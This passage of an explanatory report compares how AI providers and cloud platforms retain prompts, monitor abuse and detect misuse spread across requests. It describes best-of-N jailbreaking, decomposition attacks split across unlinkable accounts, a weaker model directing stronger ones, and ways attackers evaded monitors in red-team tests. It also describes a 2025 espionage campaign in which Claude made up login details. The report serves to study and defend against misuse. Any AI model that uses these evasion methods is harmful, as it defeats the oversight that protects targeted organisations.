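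The cybersecurity rules are stricter for ZDR customers in one respect. Besides applying its usual thresholds, OpenAI may block individual requests that its classifiers flag as suspicious. It does not explain why, but the reason is probably that it does not keep the text after the model answers. OpenAI therefore has to judge a ZDR customer's borderline request immediately, whereas it can let an ordinary customer's through and read it later if more follow.

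OpenAI warns that the error may arrive in the middle of a streamed answer, so an honest security tester might read half an explanation before it stops. The thresholds still work under ZDR because OpenAI can count flags without keeping the prompts behind them. But if a customer loses access because of that count and objects, nobody at OpenAI can reread the requests to check whether the classifier was wrong.

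### How Anthropic's API compares

In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its Covered Models, the group of especially capable models that includes Fable 5.2. Both statements can be true if Anthropic deletes most text long before the thirtieth day, but a customer can't tell from them how long Anthropic keeps an ordinary request to a smaller model.

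Anthropic is more definite about flagged content. If its classifiers flag a chat as a violation of its Usage Policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Even for organisations with ZDR, it retains the results of its safety classifiers and reserves the right to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years. This exception is much broader than OpenAI's standing one, which covers images that may show child sexual abuse. Keeping the text lets Anthropic's reviewers read it when a ZDR customer disputes a decision, but a false alarm can leave a customer's confidential text on Anthropic's servers for two years.

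Because of the storage rule for Covered Models, a customer with ordinary ZDR who calls Fable 5 gets an error with instructions to enable data retention, unless Anthropic has made an exception. The customer can turn on 30-day storage for a single workspace, a separate area within the account, and keep ZDR everywhere else. A law firm could use Fable in one workspace to research published cases, and use a smaller model in a ZDR workspace to handle client documents without leaving a routine record.

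Anthropic also accepts user codes, which are optional and should be hashed. Its *API Safeguards Tools* says the codes let the company "more precisely pinpoint violations". Customers can also ask for free additional filters that detect potentially harmful prompts in real time. The guide warns that Anthropic may suspend or end a customer's access for breaking its terms, but it gives no timetable like OpenAI's seven days. A customer with a large public product is therefore less sure how much time it would have to find one bad user.

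Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a newer feature still in beta, can give Anthropic more information than a bare code. A customer can register the people or companies it serves and name one of them in each request. The profile can include a country, an account status and a hashed email address. Anthropic distinguishes individual users of a product from companies to which the customer resells access to Claude, so it knows whether the named party may have users of its own.

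The weakness is again that the customer fills in the details, which Anthropic says it does not verify. However, the customer can create a link that takes the end user to Anthropic's own Verification Portal, so Anthropic can deal directly with someone it otherwise knows only through the customer. The profile stays on file until the customer deletes it, and ZDR does not cover it, so Anthropic may hold a record of the person after the prompts are gone.

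### Customers who retrain the model

With fine-tuning, customers can change the model itself as well as its instructions. They supply example questions with the answers they want, and OpenAI uses these to adjust a copy of the model's weights. A company might do this to get medical notes in a fixed format. But the wrong examples could weaken the model's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests.

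OpenAI therefore tests each fine-tuned model after training. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the tests cover 13 categories, including hate, sexual content involving minors and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category failed. None of the categories deals specifically with biology or cybersecurity. The closest is advice on illicit acts, for which OpenAI gives shoplifting as an example.

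This matters less than it did, because OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. The platform no longer accepts new users, and the models it offers for this kind of training belong to the older GPT-4.1 family. Existing users can still create training jobs for some months, and their finished models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models.

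## Models sold through cloud platforms

Amazon sells Claude in two forms, and both appear on the same AWS bill. AWS runs the model and handles the text when a customer uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock, but the text goes to Anthropic when the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS. Google and Microsoft also offer Claude in two forms, and the rules for OpenAI's models differ between Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Customers therefore can't tell who keeps the records or who may read them just from a model's availability on a cloud.

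| Arrangement (date of documentation) | Who runs the model | Data processor | What the provider logs | For how long | Who may read it | Does the developer receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock (23 Nov 2026) | AWS | AWS | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | AWS staff | No |
| Claude Fable through Claude Platform on AWS (13 Nov 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Yes |
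| Claude Fable on Google's Agent Platform, Google managed (23 Nov 2026) | Google | Google | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, perhaps Anthropic | Google says yes, Anthropic says the data stays in Google Cloud |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry, hosted on Azure (26 Nov 2026) | Anthropic, on Azure's computers | Anthropic | Flagged content and anything else Anthropic retains | Anthropic's terms apply | Anthropic's reviewers | Yes, as the operator |
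| Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Anthropic (26 Nov 2026) | Anthropic | Anthropic | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers | Yes |
| OpenAI models sold by Azure (last listed change Oct 2025) | Microsoft | Microsoft | A sample of suspicious prompts and answers | 30 days | Authorised Microsoft staff | No |

Anthropic sets 30 days as the minimum retention period for its Covered Models and may keep text longer for a safety investigation, whereas AWS and Google give 30 days as the maximum.

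### Bedrock before Fable 5

In Bedrock's original design, model developers couldn't see customers' text because AWS ran its own copy of each model in accounts they couldn't access.

Until June 2026 AWS kept no text either. Anthropic might have learned from AWS's classifier statistics that its models on Bedrock were receiving more violent requests, but nobody at either company could read those requests. Under a separate process for images, AWS might compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material. It would block an apparent match and might report it to the authorities.

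Many customers chose Bedrock because it kept their text private. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that the service passed companies' procurement and legal reviews because it guaranteed that model developers never saw the data.

### From sharing with Anthropic to review by AWS

Fable 5 departed from this design on 9 June 2026. In its launch post, AWS said customers had to turn on the `provider_data_share` setting before using the model. The setting let AWS keep prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic, which required 30 days' storage and human review. AWS warned that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

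In mid-June, AWS listed `provider_data_share` as the only setting that worked with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers who refused to share data could not use either model. Regulated companies in particular objected to this. InfoQ also reported that AWS had turned on the new setting and the models at the same time, without warning customers' security teams.

This first period of access lasted three days. On 12 June AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export control directive.

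The sharing rule later disappeared too. By 26 July, Anthropic was telling customers that retained Bedrock data "stays in AWS". AWS's November documentation describes a new setting, `aws_review`, under which AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days, does any human review itself and doesn't pass the text to Anthropic. The old setting still exists, but AWS labels it "legacy" and says it does not share content with developers today.

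Neither company's page gives a date or reason for the change. The word "today" also doesn't rule out that Anthropic received Bedrock text in June. A customer who used Fable 5 in those three days agreed to the sharing and should assume it may have happened.

Customers who chose the old setting can keep it, because it also permits everything that `aws_review` permits. But AWS recommends switching where possible. That seems sensible, since the old setting still gives permission for sharing, and AWS might one day use that permission again.

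### How the Bedrock settings work

A customer's setting on Bedrock limits what AWS may do, and each model has its own requirement within that limit. If a firm turns on `aws_review` for a project that uses both Fable 5.2 and the older Opus 4.8, AWS keeps the Fable traffic because Anthropic requires it, but stores nothing from Opus 4.8. If the firm sets the project to zero retention instead, Opus 4.8 works as before, but requests to Fable return an error.

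The setting applies to one region at a time, so a firm that enables Fable in Virginia has not enabled it in Stockholm. But when Bedrock sends a request to another region for processing, AWS stores the retained text there. A company with rules about where its data may be stored therefore has to check the routing as well as the setting.

An organisation's administrators can also limit what individual teams agree to, either by enforcing zero retention everywhere or by permitting storage but forbidding human review. Either rule makes Fable unavailable unless AWS has approved an exception. AWS and Anthropic decide on exceptions together, although Anthropic doesn't see the text. Some eligible customers have zero retention until the end of 2026, as an interim arrangement before Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme.

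AWS's pages differ on how much its staff may read. The data-retention page of 23 November says AWS may review Fable content on any request. According to the abuse-detection page of 4 November, AWS runs automated checks on all stored Fable traffic, but people may review only what a classifier has flagged. AWS may follow the narrower description in practice, but a customer who turns on `aws_review` is agreeing to the broader one.

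AWS's abuse-detection page also no longer mentions the statistics that AWS once said it might share with developers. If AWS has stopped sharing them, Anthropic may know less about misuse of its models on Bedrock than it did before Fable. If AWS still shares them, Anthropic can see trends but must rely on AWS to investigate them.

### OpenAI models on Bedrock, and the position of Fable 5.2

When customers use OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS stores only traffic that a classifier has flagged. It keeps this traffic for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. Eligible customers can ask for zero retention. The retention rule doesn't cover four of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run elsewhere.

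In the invented example of the study app from the previous section, users sent 200,000 requests a day, of which classifiers flagged 40. After 30 days, AWS would hold about 1,200 requests if the app used an OpenAI model on Bedrock, and 6 million if it used Fable. Almost all of the 6 million would come from students who had done nothing wrong, but investigators who learned of a new attack method could search all of those requests for it. With the OpenAI model, they couldn't find attempts the classifiers had missed, because AWS wouldn't have kept those requests.

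The same rules apply to Fable 5.2 as to Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS's abuse-detection page of 4 November doesn't list Fable 5.2 because Anthropic didn't make it a Covered Model until 9 November. The data-retention page of 23 November adds it by name to the models that need `aws_review`.

### When Anthropic runs the service and the cloud sends the bill

AWS launched Claude Platform on AWS on 11 May 2026 for customers who want to pay through an existing cloud account but use everything that Anthropic's direct API offers (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in with AWS credentials and AWS bills them, but during sign-up they also create an organisation with Anthropic and accept its terms. Anthropic then handles their data as it does on its own API. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock for companies that need to keep their data exclusively within AWS's infrastructure.

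On its information page in July, AWS asked customers to authorise the transfer of their content to Anthropic, which could process it wherever it chose. According to the November version of its guide, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the models and store content for workspaces created since 18 September 2026, but may still use other infrastructure for older ones. A new customer's text may therefore be on Amazon's computers but under Anthropic's control. On Bedrock, by contrast, AWS controls a copy of Anthropic's software.

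The two companies also describe their legal roles differently. In a late-June guide, AWS called both companies "independent data processors". Anthropic's November guide says that Anthropic is the processor for prompts and answers, while AWS processes billing and identity data. Both descriptions could refer to the same division of work, but only Anthropic's specifies which company handles the text.

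Microsoft Foundry is easier to mistake for Bedrock because it offers Claude in two forms, one labelled "Hosted on Azure" and the other hosted by Anthropic. Virtualization Review (2026) reported the general release on 30 June. At first, the Azure-hosted form offered only Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. By late November it included newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but Fable was available only in the Anthropic-hosted form. A bank that had approved Claude on the understanding that it ran in Azure would need to review that approval before its staff used Fable.

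Anthropic operates both forms. In the Azure-hosted form, Anthropic stores retained text on Azure's infrastructure, including anything its safety systems flag for its reviewers. Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. Anthropic can therefore record how often its classifiers flagged something without moving the conversations out of Azure.

Soon after the release, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* interpreted Microsoft's documentation differently and reported that flagged text could leave Azure for review. According to Anthropic's page of 26 November, that text is stored on Azure. Anthropic may have changed its practice, or InfoQ may have taken review by Anthropic to mean that the text left Azure. Either way, reviewers who work for Anthropic read the customer's flagged text.

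Microsoft offers zero data retention by Anthropic for sensitive work in Foundry, but this doesn't normally extend to Fable. The setting applies to a whole Azure subscription, and Anthropic tells customers who have it to create a separate subscription for Covered Models. In April 2026, Microsoft also told customers that it would share their contact details and usage volumes with Anthropic so that Anthropic could contact them about the model.

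Microsoft is the data processor for every partner model it hosts and sells by usage in Foundry except Claude, and it doesn't share those models' prompts or answers with their developers. Which company processes a customer's data can therefore depend on the model they use.

Anthropic's safeguards also vary between cloud products. On the direct API, a customer can have Anthropic's servers retry a blocked Fable request with another model. Foundry and the Google-managed version of Claude don't support this, so the customer's own software has to do it. When AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock, it described an automatic switch to Opus 4.8 and charged the lower Opus price for the answer. Foundry also lacks the user profiles that help Anthropic tell a customer's end users apart, so customers who want them have to create them through Anthropic's own API.

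### Google's three tiers

Google's logging rules vary by type of model, and some also depend on the customer's contract. Most small customers accept Google Cloud's online terms, while larger organisations may have a Google Cloud Master Agreement. On 23 November 2026, Google Cloud described three tiers.

| | Ordinary Google models | Google Frontier Models | Non-Google "Advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
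| Models | Google models outside the other tier | Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna |
| What Google may log | Prompts, after suspicious activity | Prompts and answers | All prompts and answers |
| For how long | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Where the log sits | In the customer's chosen region | Inside the customer's environment | Outside the customer's account |
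| Customers with a Master Agreement | No prompt logging by default | Logging, but no human review by default | No general exemption |

For ordinary models, automated classifiers look for signs of abuse. If something needs investigation, Google may store the prompts, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones and contact the customer. Customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, so Google would be able to reread suspicious requests to a Gemini model only if they came from a customer on the online terms.

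In August, Google Cloud also let customers on the online terms apply for an exemption through a form. The November page no longer mentions the form for ordinary models. Google may have withdrawn the option or moved it elsewhere.

The middle tier contains a single model, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and responses and analyse usage patterns. It also breaks the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that a computer can compare. Google staff may read flagged prompts from customers on the online terms, but by default they may not read those from customers with a Master Agreement.

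Google says that for Master Agreement customers these logs meet the standards of zero data retention, because they stay inside the customer's environment and no person at Google reviews them. This is a loose use of the term, since the logs can hold prompts and answers for 30 days, and customers can't rely on the term alone to compare this with OpenAI's promise.

The strictest tier covers other companies' most capable models. To use one, a customer has to accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 30 July 2026. Under the addendum, the customer instructs Google to store prompts and answers outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and to review them by machine or, where necessary, by authorised staff. The addendum applies regardless of the customer's earlier choices and overrides any conflicting part of the main agreement, so customers with a Master Agreement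 aren't exempt from the logging.

If a hospital group has a Master Agreement, by default Google doesn't log prompts for abuse monitoring when staff use an ordinary Gemini model. But if one project switches to Claude Fable, Google stores all prompts to that model and all its responses, and Google employees may read what the system flags.

One person can accept the addendum for a whole project if they have the authority to bind the organisation and the required permission, which administrators can withhold. Google promises 30 days' notice before it moves a feature already on general sale into this tier, so a model that a customer already uses could later need new consent.

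The tier covers Claude Opus models from 4.7 onward and Sonnet models from 5 onward only when a customer uses them with the setting for Anthropic's cyber verification programme. The addendum doesn't apply to ordinary use of those models.

Approved projects can still get zero retention for some models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Google passes requests for zero retention on OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which decides whether to approve them. Customers need this approval even if they already have one for OpenAI's direct API, or if their software already tells the API not to save responses. Once OpenAI approves a project, Google stops writing its prompts and answers to disk, but may hold them in memory for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. Google still records billing information and technical measurements.

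Google's pages give different locations for the default logs for OpenAI's models. On its abuse-monitoring page, Google promises to store logs in the region or group of regions that the customer selected for the project. A 29 November copy of its page on zero retention lists Google-owned storage in the United States for the OpenAI logs. Both could be true if customers could select only US locations for these models. A European customer would be safer asking Google before relying on the promise of storage in the selected region.

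### Does Google send Claude conversations to Anthropic?

The companies disagree most clearly about Claude Fable on Google Cloud. Anthropic's page on Covered Models said on 26 July that retained data "stays in GCP" (Google Cloud Platform), and it still said so on 23 October.

Four days later, on 27 October, however, Google Cloud's setup page for Fable 5 told customers to turn on the sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic in every location where they used the model, and said that Anthropic's own terms required this. On 23 November, Google's abuse-monitoring page still stated that customers "must enable sharing this data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring". Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* describes a feature that can pass logs for certain Advanced AI models to the companies that developed them.

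AWS updated its Bedrock pages after Anthropic relaxed the rule, and Google may not have updated its own. Or the data may stay on Google's systems, with Anthropic able to access it there. That would fit Google's abuse page, which says that both Google and model developers use automated tools on the logged data. Google's instructions are newer and more specific, so the safer assumption for a customer about to turn on a setting that authorises sharing is that Anthropic can receive the text.

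The rules for newer models are even less clear. Google places every version of Fable in its strictest tier, but the sharing requirement names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's terms for Advanced AI would probably extend that requirement to Fable 5.2, though Google doesn't say so.

All of this concerns the version of Claude that Google operates. Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes Google as the data processor for that version, so a customer who chose it for that reason would be more surprised by any sharing with Anthropic. Google Cloud also sells a version that Anthropic manages, with Google handling login and billing. Customers who buy that version know from the start that they are using Anthropic's platform.

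### OpenAI's models on Azure

The OpenAI models that Microsoft sells on Azure have no connection to ChatGPT or OpenAI's own API. A user OpenAI banned from ChatGPT could therefore use one of these models through an Azure customer's product without OpenAI seeing the requests.

Microsoft does its own abuse monitoring. Algorithms first look for repeated content or behaviour that suggests a violation. If they find it, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Another AI model usually reviews the sample first, without storing it, and people then review it where necessary. Microsoft stores the text for human review separately, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. The consultancy IntuitionLabs gives the default retention period as 30 days.

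Microsoft lets these reviewers open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. They look up individual requests by ID from secured computers, and a manager must approve their access each time. Reviewers for models deployed in the European Economic Area work there.

Some customers can have Microsoft turn off human review of their prompts and answers. Under this arrangement, called modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft doesn't store them for its staff to read. Automated systems may still check each request as it comes in. If they find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

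Customers must apply to have logging turned off, and in practice this favours large organisations. Microsoft considers only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for some advanced models. Approved customers can check that logging is off in their Azure account, where the "ContentLogging" entry should read "false". If logging is still on, the entry doesn't appear.

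OpenAI offers a control with almost the same name on its direct API. Microsoft approves customers for its own service separately, so a company that moves from OpenAI's API to Azure has to apply again.

### Filters that customers can change

Cloud companies also offer safety filters that customers can adjust, which are separate from abuse monitoring. Azure screens prompts and answers for harmful content in real time and lets every customer set how severe the content must be before the filter acts. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off, even partly.

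A charity that studies online hate speech with an OpenAI model on Azure might find that the filter keeps blocking the posts it wants to analyse. If the charity raises the threshold, the posts get through, but Microsoft's abuse monitoring is unchanged and might still select some of them for review. If the charity then gets approval for modified abuse monitoring, Microsoft stops storing its text for review, but the filter still blocks anything above the new threshold. Microsoft has a separate application form for each change.

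Adjustable filters help an honest customer control its own users, but they offer little protection against a dishonest customer, which can choose the loosest setting. To guard against dishonest customers, the provider needs checks that they can't change, such as the stored records for Fable on Bedrock.

Amazon Bedrock customers can add Guardrails, AWS's own content filter. Google Cloud customers can use Google's filter, Model Armor, to protect a product against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. Neither filter changes what AWS or Google logs under the rules for Fable.

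Encryption has a similar limit on Google Cloud. Many companies encrypt their cloud data with keys they control, so that they can cut off access by withdrawing the key. Google's abuse-monitoring logs don't use those keys in any of its three tiers, so withdrawing a key doesn't lock Google out of those logs.

Customers can also keep their own logs. On Google Cloud, they can have prompts and Claude's answers copied into a database table they control, but this is off by default. Anthropic recommends that customers on Google Cloud and Foundry keep at least the last 30 days of logs so they can investigate possible misuse. These logs can also record which of the customer's users sent a request, if the customer adds that information.

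## Why some misuse shows only in stored records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Under the new rule, whoever holds the records in a given channel must keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. By 9 November the rule covered six models, three versions each of Fable and Mythos. It also overrode terms companies had already negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned at the launch that a zero-retention agreement would not protect any traffic to these models, and that customers could not opt out.

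Anthropic expected customers to dislike this rule. The company admitted in its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic still called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

The argument for the rule is that some serious misuse is visible only to someone who compares many requests, which is possible only if the requests are kept. The rule has to cover third-party cloud platforms as well as Anthropic's own API, because if one channel kept nothing, people planning this kind of misuse would move there. Anthropic's help pages openly explain the need to keep and compare requests, but the point about people switching channels has to be inferred from the rule's scope.

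One kind of misuse Anthropic describes is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each version had a hypothetical 1% chance of success, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 would work, but each failure would look like an ordinary refused request. The other kind is a long campaign, such as espionage or data extortion, in which each task resembles normal work. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder case, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities. They had a model draft their cover letters and answer interview questions, which thousands of honest applicants also ask for.

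According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Anthropic said at launch that another reason for storing the data was to help it find and reduce false positives, which affect honest users.

### Twenty requests in one account, or five in each of four

An example with invented numbers shows how much linking requests can matter. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to someone preparing an attack are 1 to 100,000, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to send each request of a certain kind. Each such request then doubles the odds of misuse.

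| Related requests linked together | Odds of misuse | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 100,000 | 0.002% |
| 5 | 32 to 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 10 | about 1 to 98 | 1% |
| 15 | about 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 20 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |

On a service with 100 million accounts, about 1,000 would belong to attackers. If all the attackers sent the full 20 requests, about 95 honest users would match the same pattern, so a reviewer who opened the matching accounts would usually find an attacker. After five requests, about 3.1 million honest users would match, which is too many for any company to investigate to find 1,000 attackers.

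An attacker who splits the 20 requests evenly among four accounts that nobody can link leaves five in each, and each account then has a 0.03% probability of misuse. The attacker could also use accounts with different companies, reaching Fable through Anthropic's API, Bedrock and Google Cloud, and each company would hold records of only some of the requests. On Bedrock, AWS keeps the text and doesn't pass it to Anthropic. The 30-day rule therefore creates records in every channel but doesn't give anyone a way to search them all together.

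The doubling also assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once we know whether a person is honest, their earlier requests don't help us predict the next one. Real requests are rarely independent. A security tester who asks about one weakness in a server will probably ask 19 more questions about it as part of the job. If the first five requests each doubled the odds but the other 15 raised them by only 10% each, the probability after 20 would be 0.13% instead of 91%.

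Correlation between requests can also make the evidence stronger. Many people ask for help with a login page, and many ask for an email about resetting passwords. But someone who gets a copy of a particular company's login page and then an email sending its staff there is much more suspicious than either request alone suggests, so simply doubling the risk of one request would understate the combined risk.

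Linking the wrong requests causes a different error. If 20 pupils share a login and each sends one of these requests, the calculation gives the class a 91% probability of planning an attack. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that stored history helps little against someone who spreads a task across accounts the provider can't reliably link.

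### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real case came almost nine months before the rule. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

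The group's software divided the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also claimed to be testing defences for real cybersecurity firms. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in. Claude also made up some results, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check them.

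Anthropic says its detection systems eventually flagged the attack because it was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days working out how far the operation went, banning accounts as they found them and notifying affected organisations.

This case is strong evidence that checks on individual requests can miss a serious attack, but weaker evidence for keeping everyone's text. At its peak the campaign sent several requests a second, a rate no human could reach, and a company can notice that from timestamps and account numbers alone. However, it is hard to see how the investigators could have worked out which organisations were under attack without the text. The account also comes from Anthropic, which is describing its own success and doesn't say how long the group had been active before it was detected.

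### Tests of monitors that remember

Researchers have since measured how much better monitors perform when given more than one conversation. The results support the first step of Anthropic's argument, though the improvement varies and none of the monitors is close to perfect.

Brown and colleagues needed questions that safety-trained models would refuse and that weak models could not answer. Of 4,800 candidates written by an AI model, 50 biology questions passed all their filters. A weak model then broke each question into harmless-looking parts, put the parts to a strong model and assembled an answer. Asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 1% of the time, because it refused nearly everything. With the split questions, the attack succeeded about 51% of the time. (The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of that.)

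The researchers then tested detectors using AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. A standard safety filter that checked one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on the split questions, and training it on similar attacks raised this to 0.76. Next, the researchers kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model check them together. A larger model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but the smaller trained filter's rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A record of past prompts seems to help much more when the system checking it is good at finding connections. An attacker who added many harmless prompts could still sharply increase false alarms.

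*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of delivering harmful tasks to nine models, using one task involving phishing and another involving an incendiary device. When the whole task came in one prompt, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time on average. Spreading it over several turns of one conversation raised this to 26%, and using a separate session for each part raised it to 37.4%. Some models resisted all three methods about equally well, so splitting a task doesn't always help the attacker.

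A detector that looked at each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. Magnet, which combined what a user had obtained across sessions, caught 75.0% of attacks. The comparison favors Magnet in one respect, because Isak and Dressman assumed that every attacker used a single account.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a weaker model directed stronger ones. Each stronger model saw only a small piece of a cybersecurity exercise, sent from what appeared to be a different user's account. The weaker model solved none of the exercises alone but solved 37% to 40% of them this way. At modest false-alarm rates, an ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks.

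The researchers' own monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, another model reads the related conversations together. In a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same rate of false refusals caught 55%. About 99% of traffic passed with almost no extra delay.

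Six people who knew fully how the system worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They could delay detection by renaming files or changing their vocabulary, so the researchers improved the grouping. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same trick after switching accounts.

At a false-refusal rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would stop 14,700 of them. Real misuse is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the harmless traffic grew. A provider could use such a system to choose what its staff should read, but would have trouble using it to block people automatically.

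A monitor can also flag an attack at the wrong moment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on synthetic records of AI agents at work. In split tasks, the first alarm fell within the harmful stretch of the record in only 33% to 50% of harmful cases. The monitors also flagged cases where the model had refused to help.

All of these experiments used staged attacks, and there is less public evidence about real ones. rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August risk report, highlighted attacks in which someone used a customer's compromised account or API key against that customer's own systems, data or staff. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across requests. This may be the most persuasive reason for an honest company to accept some monitoring, since the company itself would be the victim. But no count more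 exact than "several" is available, and outsiders can't check whether a simpler alarm, such as one for a key suddenly used in a new country, would have worked as well.

### Does the text itself have to stay?

A weak form of the argument's second step is true. A monitor that compares requests needs some memory of them, but that memory doesn't always have to contain their text. In the calculation above, a company could keep one running total for each account and delete every prompt. OpenAI already does something similar when it counts cybersecurity flags for customers with ZDR.

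Magnet suggests a more detailed version, which checks each session against a fixed list of dangerous capabilities and adds any that the user obtained to that user's inventory. A provider could keep the inventory and delete the conversation. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing to the inventory, so an attacker can't hide the evidence among unrelated chats.

A list of things to check for can include only what its writers already know about. Isak and Dressman compare this with antivirus software that recognises only known threats. Investigators who learn about a new method of attack can search stored conversations for it, but a list made before then has no entry for it. Reviewers can also read the stored conversations to discover that an alarm was wrong.

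The case for long storage is weaker for best-of-N attacks. Hundreds of near-identical prompts may arrive within an hour, so a system could compare short fingerprints of them and delete the fingerprints the next day.

Running totals and inventories are still records about a customer. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises companies to ask whether "zero retention" covers metadata and safety signals as well as prompts.

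Like Anthropic, OpenAI says that risks often emerge over several interactions. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, told reporters this in August 2026 and gave the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. But OpenAI said it could look for such patterns without gaining access to the customer's sensitive data. Both companies have since turned to systems in which the customer can hold the records.

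### Would misuse move to an exempt channel?

The third step has the least direct evidence. No public study compares misuse in channels with and without records, and such a study would be hard to do because researchers would have little to count in the channels without them. The step is still plausible, because an attacker who knows that one cloud keeps no records has a reason to prefer it, and buying through that cloud may take little extra effort.

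Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Attackers may have avoided Fable and Mythos because records are compulsory for those models. They may also have avoided Fable because its classifiers block so much cybersecurity work, which is closer to Anthropic's explanation. Fable was also available for less than three of the nine months.

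The espionage campaign doesn't fit the third step well. In September 2025, AWS kept no text from customers who used Claude on Bedrock, yet a well-resourced state group ran at least part of its operation where Anthropic could monitor it. Perhaps the group didn't know or didn't care, or perhaps other groups did use Bedrock and nobody noticed.

An incident reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* suggests that a route a developer overlooks can stay open for weeks. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained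 it within 90 minutes. The contractors used a gap they had come across, so the case is weak evidence about attackers who compare channels before choosing one.

Anthropic's policy exempts some routes from retention. Customers with ZDR can still use Opus without storage, and an attacker who needs only that level of help has no reason to use Fable. Anthropic also lets some eligible companies use Fable without retention for a limited time, for their internal business applications. Restricting this to internal use makes sense if the worry is anonymous users, because a bank, for example, can identify its employees. It does less against stolen keys, which may belong to such a company.

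### Why customers objected

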